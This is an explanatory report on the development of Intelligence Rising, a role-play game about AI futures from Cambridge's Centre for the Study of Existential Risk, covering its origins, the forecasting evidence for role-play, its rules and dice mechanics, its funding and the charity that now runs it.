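# Intelligence Rising: how an AI futures role-play game was developed at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

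## What is Intelligence Rising, and why did its designers choose role-play?

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Players act as heads of government, technology executives and their advisers, and work through a decade or more of fast AI progress. Shahar Avin developed it with Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others. Avin works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Gruetzemacher is a business professor at Wichita State University in the United States, and Fox studied computer science at Oxford.

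A session lasts about four hours and usually has four to twelve players, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes the typical line-up as four teams, some playing governments such as China and the United States and others companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each round represents two years. The teams negotiate and then commit to actions, such as passing a law or starting a research project, some of which they may keep secret. The facilitator, who runs the game, decides the results and tells the players how the world has changed. Most sessions reach ten to fourteen years ahead. Afterwards, the facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they would dispute.

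The game grew out of a three-person exercise that Avin joined in July 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects until it closed in 2024.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of AI by comparing them with older inventions. Transformative AI changes society about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced level of technology in the game, changes it as much as farming or the steam engine, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions. CSER adds that the change must be practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. RTAI is defined by its effects on society, so players can reach it without first agreeing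 on what would count as human-level intelligence in a machine.

### Avin's survey of futures methods

Avin made the general case for role-play in *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), a survey of the ways people explore AI's future. In the abstract, Avin acknowledges that no tool can reliably predict that future, but says tools can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing which ones to aim for. In the survey's reprint as a book chapter, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" to describe how people focus on utopia or catastrophe and overlook the possibilities in between.

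Fiction is the most abundant and least constrained source of AI futures. But writers have to entertain, extreme futures sell, and nobody holds novelists to account for misleading ones. Film and television also tend to give AI a body, which draws attention away from algorithms and networks that have none. Studies from a single discipline, such as an economist's book on jobs or a philosopher's on superintelligence, are carefully argued because their authors have reputations to protect. But their predictions have fared poorly, and disagreement among experts can leave readers unable to act.

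Other methods pool the views of many people. Surveys show what respondents currently believe but not why, and every estimate could be wrong in the same way. Interdisciplinary studies go deeper but risk groupthink, and their organisers must find a scope that is broad enough to be useful but narrow enough to manage. Governments and academies also collect and synthesise evidence, though Avin observes that these official reviews often steer clear of questions on which the evidence is thin or experts are divided, and those may be the questions most in need of study. Extrapolation from data trends starts from measurements that few people contest, but it can fail because technical progress can speed up, reinforce itself or jump.

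All of these leave the audience passive. Participatory workshops involve the audience, and they can lend legitimacy to policy when governments, experts and the public all take part. However, they are expensive, and Avin knew of none on long-term AI. Video games let players try out alternatives, within the limits of what a developer can program.

Avin had run into those limits himself while managing a project in which the developer Shai Shapira built a mod, or add-on, for the strategy game *Civilization V*. As CSER describes it, AI research in the modified game first brings benefits and can end in a superintelligence that gives its discoverer mastery of science. If players have invested too little in safety research, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everyone loses immediately. Avin told MIT Technology Review that the team wanted to test its own understanding of the risk in a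 simulated world and see how players would respond. The mod was also public outreach. But players could not invent a treaty or a law that the developer had not foreseen, and Avin writes in his survey that video games in general hardly allow people to imagine a future together.

Role-play does allow this. Its results depend heavily on the facilitator and on the expertise in the room, and gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session. Hobbyists could already buy role-play games about AI, but Avin thought these shared the faults of fiction. He concluded that realistic, participatory role-plays grounded in data were getting too little attention. He also concluded that they could use the results of other methods, such as a survey result or a trend line, as material for a scenario.

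Avin argues that role-play has been neglected, not that it is strictly better than other tools. He compares the tools by his own judgement, with examples that he admits reflect his region, language and discipline. He had played in the Oxford exercise in 2017, and the designers date the game's development from 2018, so he was already building the kind of tool the survey called for by the time it appeared. The claim in a note at the head of the reprint, that the survey's conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, is therefore too simple.

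### When does role-play suit a problem?

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives five conditions under which role-play is suitable. Three come from Edward Parson, who wrote on policy games in the 1990s, and two from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School.

Parson's conditions, as the designers report them, are that key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, that the parties' options are ambiguous or poorly known, and that large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. AI development clearly meets the first condition, because when one company releases a system, its rivals and its government respond, and their response shapes what the company does next. The options are unclear too. Players in the early games tried taxing and breaking up technology companies, luring away researchers,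 espionage, and interfering with the supply of specialised hardware. AI development also meets the third condition, but the game represents it less well because it reduces a long list of governments, firms, militaries and campaign groups to about four teams.

Armstrong's conditions are large changes and conflict. Armstrong (2001) explains in *Role Playing* that experts do well with small changes because these fall within their experience, while large changes fall outside it. The designers acknowledge assuming that AI would bring changes that large within a decade or so, which was disputed when they wrote. Conflict is easier to establish, since states compete for power and companies for researchers and markets. These parties also share an interest in avoiding disaster, but Armstrong counts groups with similar objectives and different strategies as being in conflict, so the condition still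 holds.

The designers leave out another of Armstrong's conditions, which weakens their case. He found that role-play works best with few parties, ideally two, because a larger cast is hard to match to reality. His example is a mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where from 1908 students acted out the choice of a presidential candidate for the party out of office. In the years when there were also opinion polls, the convention and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times out of twelve. A game with four or more teams is closer to that convention than to a negotiation between two sides.

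### The forecasting evidence

Avin and colleagues also argue that role-play produces better forecasts than unaided judgement in some situations. They cite an encyclopedia entry by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong, which draws on a series of experiments.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students, treated as novices, to think about how each side in a conflict would see things and then predict what it would decide. Over nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices took the roles in the same conflicts and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

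*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an earlier experiment based on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by Dutch artists. Role-players, most of them students, read a description of their role and then a description of the conflict. They negotiated, typically for 30 to 90 minutes, and marked their decision on a fixed list. Other participants read the material and chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same by e-mail. Role-play was right in 64% of cases, the game theorists in 37% and the other participants, who used unaided judgement, in 28%.

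The improvement came from the interaction rather than from knowing the roles. For two of the conflicts, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. This finding is the part of the evidence most useful to the designers of Intelligence Rising, who argue that one expert cannot think through the moves and countermoves of several parties alone.

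*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three new conflicts to five of the earlier ones. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
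| Appliance maker and supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in every conflict, although it was still wrong more often than right about the artists and the takeover. There is less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Green took much of his 2002 role-play data from Armstrong and carried five of those conflicts into the 2005 paper. Armstrong warns that researchers who pick past disputes may favour ones that would surprise an expert. Green checked for something similar in 2005 and found that role-play cut the game theorists' errors by about as much on the conflicts they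 found easy (49%) as on the hard ones (45%). This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only eight cases.

Little of this accuracy carries over to a scenario that runs for ten years. Each experiment asked for one decision, from a list of three to six, in a dispute whose facts were already on record. Researchers could check the answer because the dispute had ended or, for the 1982 American football strike, which Armstrong forecast in advance, because it ended within months. Intelligence Rising has no such list, and each round builds on the one before. If players got each of five linked decisions right 62% of the time, with independent errors, they would get the whole sequence right about 9% of the time. Even this is generous, because the 62% comes from choosing among a few given options. Parson's condition that options be poorly known therefore makes role-play attractive in circumstances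 where nobody has measured its accuracy.

In Green's experiments the players decided the outcome, but in Intelligence Rising the facilitator, sometimes with the help of dice, determines whether a research project succeeds and what a new technology does to the economy. A forecast drawn from the game would therefore partly reflect the facilitator's unaided judgement, which role-play is supposed to improve on. The pace of events is also an assumption. Avin and colleagues write that they sped up the timeline partly because they could not stage a realistic role-play in the politics of 2050 or 2100, and partly to make the game more dramatic. They say they point out this bias in every debrief.

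The designers put more weight on another claimed benefit, that role-play produces improbable but important scenarios that other methods miss. This may be true, but the experiments cannot confirm it because they measured only how close forecasts came to the actual decision. Even the second scoring method in Green's 2002 paper, which gave partial credit for near misses, measured closeness to that decision.

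### Teaching and exploration

Avin and colleagues gave the game two purposes in 2020: to train AI developers and policy professionals for the social and ethical problems ahead, and to explore possible futures. By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues restated the teaching purpose as raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI, and described the game as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". They add that its open-ended actions keep it useful for exploration. CSER also lists the aim of making RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students.

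These purposes can conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, which is a reasonable way to teach officials about the harm delay can cause. But if governments fall behind in session after session, someone using the game to explore possible futures learns little, because the designers built in that tendency. Similarly, a game designed to make an outcome feel plausible is a poor way to find out whether it is. Exploration also needs players who already know how an AI laboratory or a defence ministry works, while the people with the most to learn from a session often do not.

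## How did a free-form exercise become a game with rules, 2017 to 2019?

In the July 2017 exercise at FHI, Avin played with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked there. The exercise had no fixed rules. CSER records that it "did not end well" but does not explain what went wrong. CSER treats the game as Avin's idea, inspired by the exercise, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit all three players with first exploring the idea. Avin was the one who kept working on it.

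Sources date the game to 2017, 2018 or 2019, depending on what they count as the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 2017 as the year of Avin's first game and 2018 as the start of development, but they also write that the game was "created in 2019", when it first had a full set of rules. Axios also gives 2019. The name dates from around 2019 too. According to CSER, the project had no name until Avin received a seed grant and began working with people at several universities. The name was in use by 7 October 2019, when he gave colleagues at the centre an update on "Intelligence Rising".

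It is harder to establish who worked on the early version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher revised the exercise at CSER for two years after July 2017. But Gruetzemacher came to CSER as a summer visitor in 2019. He was then at Auburn University in Alabama and had not yet finished his doctoral dissertation on forecasting transformative AI. CSER (2020) reports that during the visit he "contributed substantially" to what it calls Avin's scenario exercise. Fox was in Oxford's engineering department and had co-written a paper with CSER's Simon Beard on ways of estimating the likelihood of existential hazards. The 2025 paper lists 2020 as the year of Fox's first game, although it also reports that he worked on the early exercise and attended the 2019 design sprint. The date appears in a table of facilitators, so it may refer to the first game he ran, and he could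 have helped with the design before then. CSER's reports from 2019 name only Avin as running the exercises.

### How a free-form game worked

Avin and colleagues call the early format "unstructured". The facilitator agreed the scenario and roles with the players or their organiser before the session if possible, and otherwise settled them at the start. Players could be presidents, defence officials or diplomats, run technology, robotics or weapons companies, or represent a university, an advocacy group, the European Union or the United Nations.

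The designers tried two ways of briefing players. In some games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss the strategic questions that interested them and add detail to the role. This was thorough but slow, since briefing twelve players would take three to six hours. In other games, the facilitator described the scenario and the available roles and asked players to do their own reading.

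The scenario began at a date between 2020 and 2028, and each turn then followed much the same course:

1. Players negotiated with one another, for example over sharing data, money or computer hardware.
2. They chose private actions, which they disclosed only to the facilitator, and public actions, which everyone could see.
3. The facilitator decided what the actions led to, sometimes with the help of a random number generator.
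4. The facilitator told individual teams about any secret results and described the rest in a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

A game typically had four to eight turns of one or two years each, so it covered between four and sixteen years. According to CSER, play usually continued until RTAI emerged.

Players had to pursue the goals of their role within realistic limits, but the designers did not want them to be too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. Real leaders sometimes do unlikely things, and the game would leave those out if everyone always made the most probable choice. Players could also add their own details to the facilitator's account of the world.

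In the debrief, players also judged how well their role had met its goals. The designers considered the debrief crucial because players' objections exposed the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Avin and colleagues report more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, nearly all free-form. At the Augmented Intelligence Summit in March 2019, a meeting of policy, research and business leaders, Avin ran a scenario simulation in a 90-minute slot. The programme, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes groups of people on "Earth 2045" pursuing goals and reporting back on whether they succeeded.

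The 2020 paper also reproduces the final state of a small game in Cambridge, in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. Several sources had confirmed to the New York Times that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing a small city on Mars, and its first 10,000 citizens were due to arrive that year.

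This story is a good example of what a free-form game could produce. It connects jobs, welfare, AI safety and space, and leaves the most important question, whether the AGI is safe, unresolved. It has little value as a forecast, since even the precise unemployment rate reflects the facilitator's judgement.

### Why the designers wanted rules

The exercise changed partly because its results, according to Avin and colleagues, depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or understanding of how AI, companies and governments work. They tried to improve this understanding by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. But even a well-read facilitator has to decide within minutes what happens when, say, a government breaks up a technology company, and another facilitator might decide differently.

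The designers also found it difficult to identify patterns across such varied games. They list 21 topics that came up at least once, from hardware supply chains and autonomous weapons to religion and social robots, and a single game often touched on five or more. The cast, the starting date, the length and the players' expertise could all change from one game to the next, so if cooperation collapsed in one game and survived in another, any of these differences could have been the cause.

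Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that, in the early games, actors with neither the capacity for advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had very few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much. They use this to defend having so few teams. The argument is partly circular, because the facilitator decided how much a campaign group or a UN agency could achieve. If the facilitator believed that such groups have little influence over AI, the games would have produced that result. The designers do acknowledge in the 2020 paper that they concentrated on powerful actors and left out marginalised points of view.

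CSER also gives practical reasons for adopting fixed rules, which it says made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. These are the designers' own assessments, but the last point is plausible, because few people could run a game while every result depended on one person's knowledge of AI and geopolitics.

### The grant and the 2019 design sprint

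Money for the project came from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants totalling $875,150, paid out on 21 March. Avin received $40,000 for "scaling up scenario role-play for AI strategy research and training" and for improving the supply of new researchers. The fund expected him to spend it on an academic research assistant and other research expenses.

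Fund manager Matt Wage explained that the fund made the grant because it thought well of Avin's earlier work and several people it trusted had recommended him. Wage did not discuss whether role-play is a good way to study AI, so the grant is better evidence of Avin's reputation than of the method's merits. The grant is probably the seed grant that CSER mentions, since Avin and colleagues acknowledge no other funding in their paper.

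The total number of exercises roughly doubled in about five months. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), prepared in April, says that Avin had run over a dozen, and in September CSER reported a total of over thirty. Both reports mention participants from leading AI laboratories. The grant may not have been the only cause of the increase, as Gruetzemacher also arrived that summer.

The rules came out of a five-day design sprint at FHI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the sprint to late summer 2019 in one place and to September in another. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox worked there with a wider group that included Eran Dror and the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg. On his podcast, Remake, Dror describes the game as a collaboration with FHI and his Remake Labs, meant to teach decision-makers about the risks and effects of accelerating AI.

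The group produced the first complete structured version, a tabletop game. They still regarded it as a draft, and a second sprint at FHI followed in February 2020. On the project's early website, Intelligence Rising, the team asked for test players to help find the best design. Knowledge of AI, international relations or role-playing games was useful but not essential, and the team aimed to match players of a similar level.

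### The first tabletop version

Avin and colleagues describe a game for eight players in four teams:

| Team | Roles |
|---|---|
| United States government | President; secretary of defense |
| Chinese government | President; minister of national defence |
| Alphabet, the parent company of Google | Chief executive; head of the AI laboratory |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | Chief executive; head of the AI laboratory |

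The designers chose this cast to explore how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built, and how far a state will pay for the harm its own companies cause. They also wanted to see how companies divide their effort between risky basic research and products that make money sooner, and when a team keeps its research secret. Each player received one sheet about their organisation and another about their character, which partly replaced the old individual briefings.

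The EU, which had one of the three presidencies in the Cambridge game, no longer had a team. Neither did universities, campaign groups or international bodies. A player who wanted a treaty organisation now had to propose one during the game.

The largest change was to how research worked. In a free-form game, players could announce any AI project and the facilitator would decide how it went. The tabletop version has a technology tree, laid out from left to right, and teams must make progress on earlier technologies before starting later ones. Each technology has associated products and capabilities. A product card lists the technology it requires and its effects on the numbers tracked in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall setting the game's rate of progress above their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking that real progress might be faster than they had expected.

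Every turn, each organisation has a limited amount of "talent", the game's unit of AI researchers, to divide between research, which advances it along the tree, and development, which turns technologies into products and capabilities. It can do either openly or in secret. In 2019, the designers saw that a critical mass of good researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, had led to breakthroughs, which made other good researchers want to join. They therefore made talent the scarce resource, but later came to regard computing power as the dominant factor.

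### A research turn

Dice determine whether a project succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. The 2020 paper does not give the number needed for a success. The example below assumes that a die succeeds on a 6 and that one success is enough to complete a project. Each die then has a 5/6 chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of *n* dice succeeds is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's slides for players of the later online version, gives an easier rule for resolving actions, where a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. The table shows the chance of at least one success under each rule.

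| Talent on the project | Success on a 6 (assumed for 2019) | Success on a 5 or 6 (later slides) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |
| 4 | 52% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% |
| 6 | 67% | 91% |

Suppose Alphabet and Tencent have four units of talent each and both want the same technology. Each has a 52% chance of getting it this turn. Alphabet also uses an action to lure researchers away from Tencent, and the facilitator rules that one unit of talent moves. If neither company has succeeded by next turn, Alphabet rolls five dice and Tencent three. Alphabet's chance rises to 60% and Tencent's falls to 42%, so Alphabet leads by 18 percentage points. If Alphabet had instead recruited a researcher from outside the game, its chance would still have risen to 60%, but Tencent's would have stayed at 52%, so Alphabet would have led by 8 points.

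Poaching therefore gives a team more than twice the advantage of ordinary hiring, if both are equally likely to work. It has an even larger effect on which company gets the technology alone. When both companies have four dice, each has a 25% chance of being the only one to succeed. After the poaching, Alphabet's chance is 35% and Tencent's is 17%. This 18-point lead does not depend much on the assumed threshold, and would be 16 points under the easier rule.

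Yet the move does not advance technical progress overall. The two companies still roll eight dice between them, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 77%. One company gains entirely at the other's expense. Avin and colleagues wanted scarce talent to create this kind of adversarial tension, which they hoped would push players towards more creative solutions.

The advantage also builds up over several turns, because technologies come in sequence. At these odds, a team that puts five talent into one project at a time needs about five turns on average to complete three successive technologies, while a team with three talent needs about seven. In a game of five to seven turns, this could decide who reaches the most advanced technologies. But talent gives diminishing returns within a single project. A team with five talent has a 60% chance of a breakthrough if it puts them all on one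 project. If it splits them three and two between different projects, it has the same chance of at least one breakthrough and might get two, so concentrating makes sense only when the team wants one particular technology quickly.

### Policy actions and the state of the world

Everything outside research remained open-ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that each team could take two policy actions a turn, which created an "attention economy". A president who used one on an election and the other on espionage had none left for AI regulation. Teams committed to their actions without knowing what the others had chosen, so a government had to decide whether to rely on a company's promise before seeing whether the company kept it. The facilitator then resolved all the actions together, but handled secret actions and research projects privately.

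The same paper lists four resources for each team: a budget, soft power (broadly, influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power (hacking and defence against it). Each resource was a number that policy actions could change, and the facilitator used these numbers to judge whether later actions succeeded.

The 2020 paper describes a measure of global instability called "world chaos", but doesn't mention the limit of two actions or the four resources. World chaos combined various harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as the description of the first version, but leave world chaos out of their list of that version's key features.

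The two accounts are compatible, because the game could have had all of these features. The earlier account is more reliable on what existed in 2019, since the designers wrote it within months of the sprint. By 2025 they had run dozens of games under revised rules and could easily have attributed a later addition to the first version. But the 2020 paper is short and may have left out details of a game that was still changing.

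The rules replaced only part of the facilitator's judgement. Dice rolls now determined whether a research project worked, but the facilitator still decided whether a treaty held or a bribe succeeded. The designers had also built some of their own views about AI into the technology tree, so any mistake in them would recur in every game. Free-form games had a similar weakness, since Avin ran so many of them himself. But because the tree was printed, players could see its assumptions and dispute them, which they could not do with assumptions in a facilitator's head.

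## How did the game move online, and then out of the university?

In February 2020, after several months of running the tabletop game, the designers returned to FHI for a second design sprint. Their own account is the only source for that date. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes a photograph from the first sprint, which left the institute's Petrov Room covered in sticky notes.

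Covid-19 soon made it impossible to seat eight players around a table. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the team began testing an online version in April 2020, developed it for another year and a half, and resumed in-person games in 2022. Their paper lists the changes from the February sprint together with those from the move online, so some of the new rules may not have resulted from the pandemic.

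The paper names nine contributors to the online game. Five had worked on the first sprint, and Lara Mani, Markus Salmela, Eran Aviram and Craig Chirouaki-Lewin joined them. The larger team brought in expertise in risk communication and game design, and CSER also lists evaluation among the team's skills. The three researchers who wrote the 2020 paper had trained in the philosophy of science, information systems and computer science, not game design.

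### The rules of the online version

Players opened the game's materials in Google Slides and talked on Discord, a platform for text, voice and video chat. CSER says the new rules were meant to keep the game focused on its main purposes and make sessions easier to evaluate. The designers do not explain each change separately, but most of the changes would have eased problems in the earlier versions.

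The technology tree had been too complex, so the online version reduced it to two lanes with four levels, which made each team's progress easier to see. One lane covers language and world-modelling, the ability to represent how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth level can lead to two kinds of RTAI: AGI, defined in the game as a single agent pursuing goals, and comprehensive AI services (CAIS), an idea from the FHI researcher Eric Drexler. As Sandberg explains it, an economy of such services might bring the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks of an AI agent.

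The slides shown to Intelligence Rising players give an example from the first level of the language lane. A team that develops a general language model gains one unit of talent, which gives it another die to roll and so makes further success more likely. The team can then release a prompt-continuation product, worth one point of budget, or build an automated propaganda capability, worth one point of soft power.

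In the free-form game, players decided in the debrief how well their own role had done. The online version has formal victory conditions. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if it leads in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget by three points for a full turn. Suppose the United States has 8 points of cyber power and China, in second place, has 5. China has one turn to gain a point or lower the American score by one, and if it fails, the United States wins. The delay gives rivals time to respond, but also a reason to attack.

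Everyone loses if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero, or if any team develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures. This gives teams a reason to cooperate, but the victory conditions also encourage rivalry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states often try to accumulate power because it is a way to win, so an arms build-up during a session is partly a product of the rules.

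The designers also wrote a set of "concerns", harmful consequences of AI applications that players can try to mitigate. Previously the facilitator had to think up many of these harms during play. With predefined concerns, two groups that release the same product can face the same problem, which makes their games easier to compare.

Unaddressed concerns lower global stability, so a company can benefit from a product while everyone suffers the harm. If automated propaganda carries a concern about disinformation, for example, the company that builds it keeps the extra soft power, but every team moves closer to the shared loss. A government may then have to use one of its two actions to limit the damage. At least one of those actions must now be public, which gives the other teams something to react to.

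CSER says the team also simplified how facilitators resolve unusual actions. When the US government tries to nationalise a company, for instance, the facilitator can require an extra check that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Elections take place every two turns, or four years. A dice roll decides who controls the US government, and the facilitator takes account of conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference.

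These procedures still left a lot to the facilitator's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation and decided whether an advanced AI system was safe.

### The final safety check

A team that deploys RTAI has to roll dice to find out whether its system is safe. If several teams reach RTAI on the final turn, each rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

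The designers have not published the chances used in the game. If two teams each have a 70% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49%, although each team sees a 70% chance for its own. For *n* teams that each have a chance *p*, the chance that all the systems are safe is *p*ⁿ. At 70% each, this falls to 34% for three teams and 24% for four. To match one team's 70%, two teams would each need a chance of about 84%.

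The rule makes safety research more valuable when teams share it. If one of the two teams raises its odds to 90% and keeps the method secret, the overall chance rises from 49% to 63%. If it shares the method and the other team also reaches 90%, the overall chance rises to 81%. Even a selfish team has a reason to share, because a rival's failure would ruin its victory. But safety technologies are separate projects in the technology tree, so the talent a company assigns to them is not available for the race to RTAI.

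The arithmetic assumes that the systems fail independently. This is true of separate dice rolls, but real systems could fail for the same reason if their developers used similar methods. If two systems always succeeded or failed together, the chance that both were safe would be 70% rather than 49%. Sharing a safety method could make shared failures more likely, so the game may overstate the danger from each additional developer and simplify the benefit of sharing.

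Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that even when all parties have kept to a treaty and waited until they are highly confident of safety, the ending typically still depends on a dice roll. Facilitators can also use a "defection check", in which they secretly ask each party whether it is complying. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

### Computing power and the policy tree

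The core rules changed little between September 2020 and July 2024, but the designers added to them. The online game had treated research capacity as a single quantity covering researchers, data and computing power, which made a chip shortage difficult to represent. If China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, the facilitator could slow American research only by lowering the same number that would fall if researchers left. At a participant's request, the designers created a separate mechanic for computing power.

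In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree", which reflected the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. Players in government teams had often struggled to think of effective regulation, and a tree of known policies would presumably help them, although the designers do not give this as their reason. The tree could also steer players towards policies that researchers already favour, and players may invent fewer laws of their own. The freedom to invent them was part of Avin's case for role-play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so it provides no evidence on whether the tree led to better decisions.

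### Playing online and in person

When in-person games resumed, the designers kept the digital materials, which players opened on laptops or phones. Facilitators noticed that players were often more engaged in person, partly because email distracted them less. Players also tended to be more creative, which the facilitators attributed to teammates debating face to face. Online, negotiations were spread across many video chats and private messages, and facilitators found it harder to follow the state of the game world.

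Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless write that these differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged. This is hard to reconcile with their remark about creativity, since the players' actions drive the story. Readers cannot check the claim because the paper does not report the two formats separately. The location column in its appendix evidently does not show how people played, since it marks only three of the 13 games from 2020 and 2021 as remote, although in-person play had not yet resumed.

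The length of a session proved harder to change. Even an abbreviated game takes about three hours, Axios reported in 2025. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". The free-form game is still among the five versions CSER counts: the online and tabletop games, an educational board game, and two free-form games, one for large groups and the other for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

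### Who played the game

The appendix lists 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024, of which 22 were paid and 21 unpaid.

| Client | Games | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 | 4 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
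| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

The paper's main text describes all five conference games as unpaid and divides the other 38 games into 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39, one too many. The appendix marks one conference game, held in the United States in March 2023, as paid. The main text seems to have counted this game twice, once with the unpaid conference games and once with the paid workshops.

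Most sessions outside conferences had eight to twelve players, while conference games had 20 to 60. All five conferences were effective altruism conferences. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The designers found clients through word of mouth, and these clients tended to be groups already interested in AI strategy and risk.

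The appendix has no category for governments, although ministers and officials are among the people the designers most want to teach. But Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, lists government AI policy and foresight teams among its clients in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements*. Their games could be among the three marked "other", or outside the paper's analysis.

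The charity recorded 19 games between its registration in November 2022 and April 2024, while the paper's appendix lists 14 for the same period. The paper excludes policy-tree games and newer facilitators, which probably explains at least part of the gap. The charity's figure of 152 participants is only an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 19 games by an assumed average of eight players.

### From a research project to a charity

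Clients were paying for games well before the charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, registered on 7 November 2022. The first paid game in the appendix took place in May 2021. By the time the charity registered, the three facilitators had run 27 of the 43 games, 11 of them paid. Of the remaining 16, 11 were paid, so the share of paid games rose from 41% to 69%.

The trustees write that they founded the charity to take over a research project that CSER had run with eight collaborators, including volunteers and people from other academic centres. The charity also made it easier for a single organisation to collect fees, employ people and own the game, although the trustees do not give this as their motive. The charity took over operations in 2022, under Avin's direction. It appointed Sanjana Kashyap as chief operating officer in June 2023 and began to pay for most of the organisational work.

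The charity's first purpose, according to its *Governing document* on the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, is to educate the public, particularly current and future decision-makers, about the impact and governance of transformative technologies through workshops, training and other resources. It also promotes research to inform this teaching and publishes the useful results. Research therefore supports the teaching, which is consistent with the designers' view of the game as primarily a teaching tool.

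The charity began running the game before it owned it. The annual report, which covers the period to 5 April 2024, records that nine original collaborators had transferred their intellectual property to the charity. It does not name them, but they are probably the nine people whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit with the online version. The paper dates the transfer to 2024. If both accounts are right, it took place between January and early April, more than a year after the charity began running the game.

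The charity remained closely connected to CSER. Two of its three trustees, Avin and Jessica Bland, worked there full-time, while the third, Peter Glenday, worked at the School of International Futures, which specialises in foresight. The accounts date their appointments to 7 November 2022, but Open Charities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, a copy of the register's data, gives 7 October. The dates may differ because the trustees passed the resolution appointing themselves at an October meeting, before the charity was registered.

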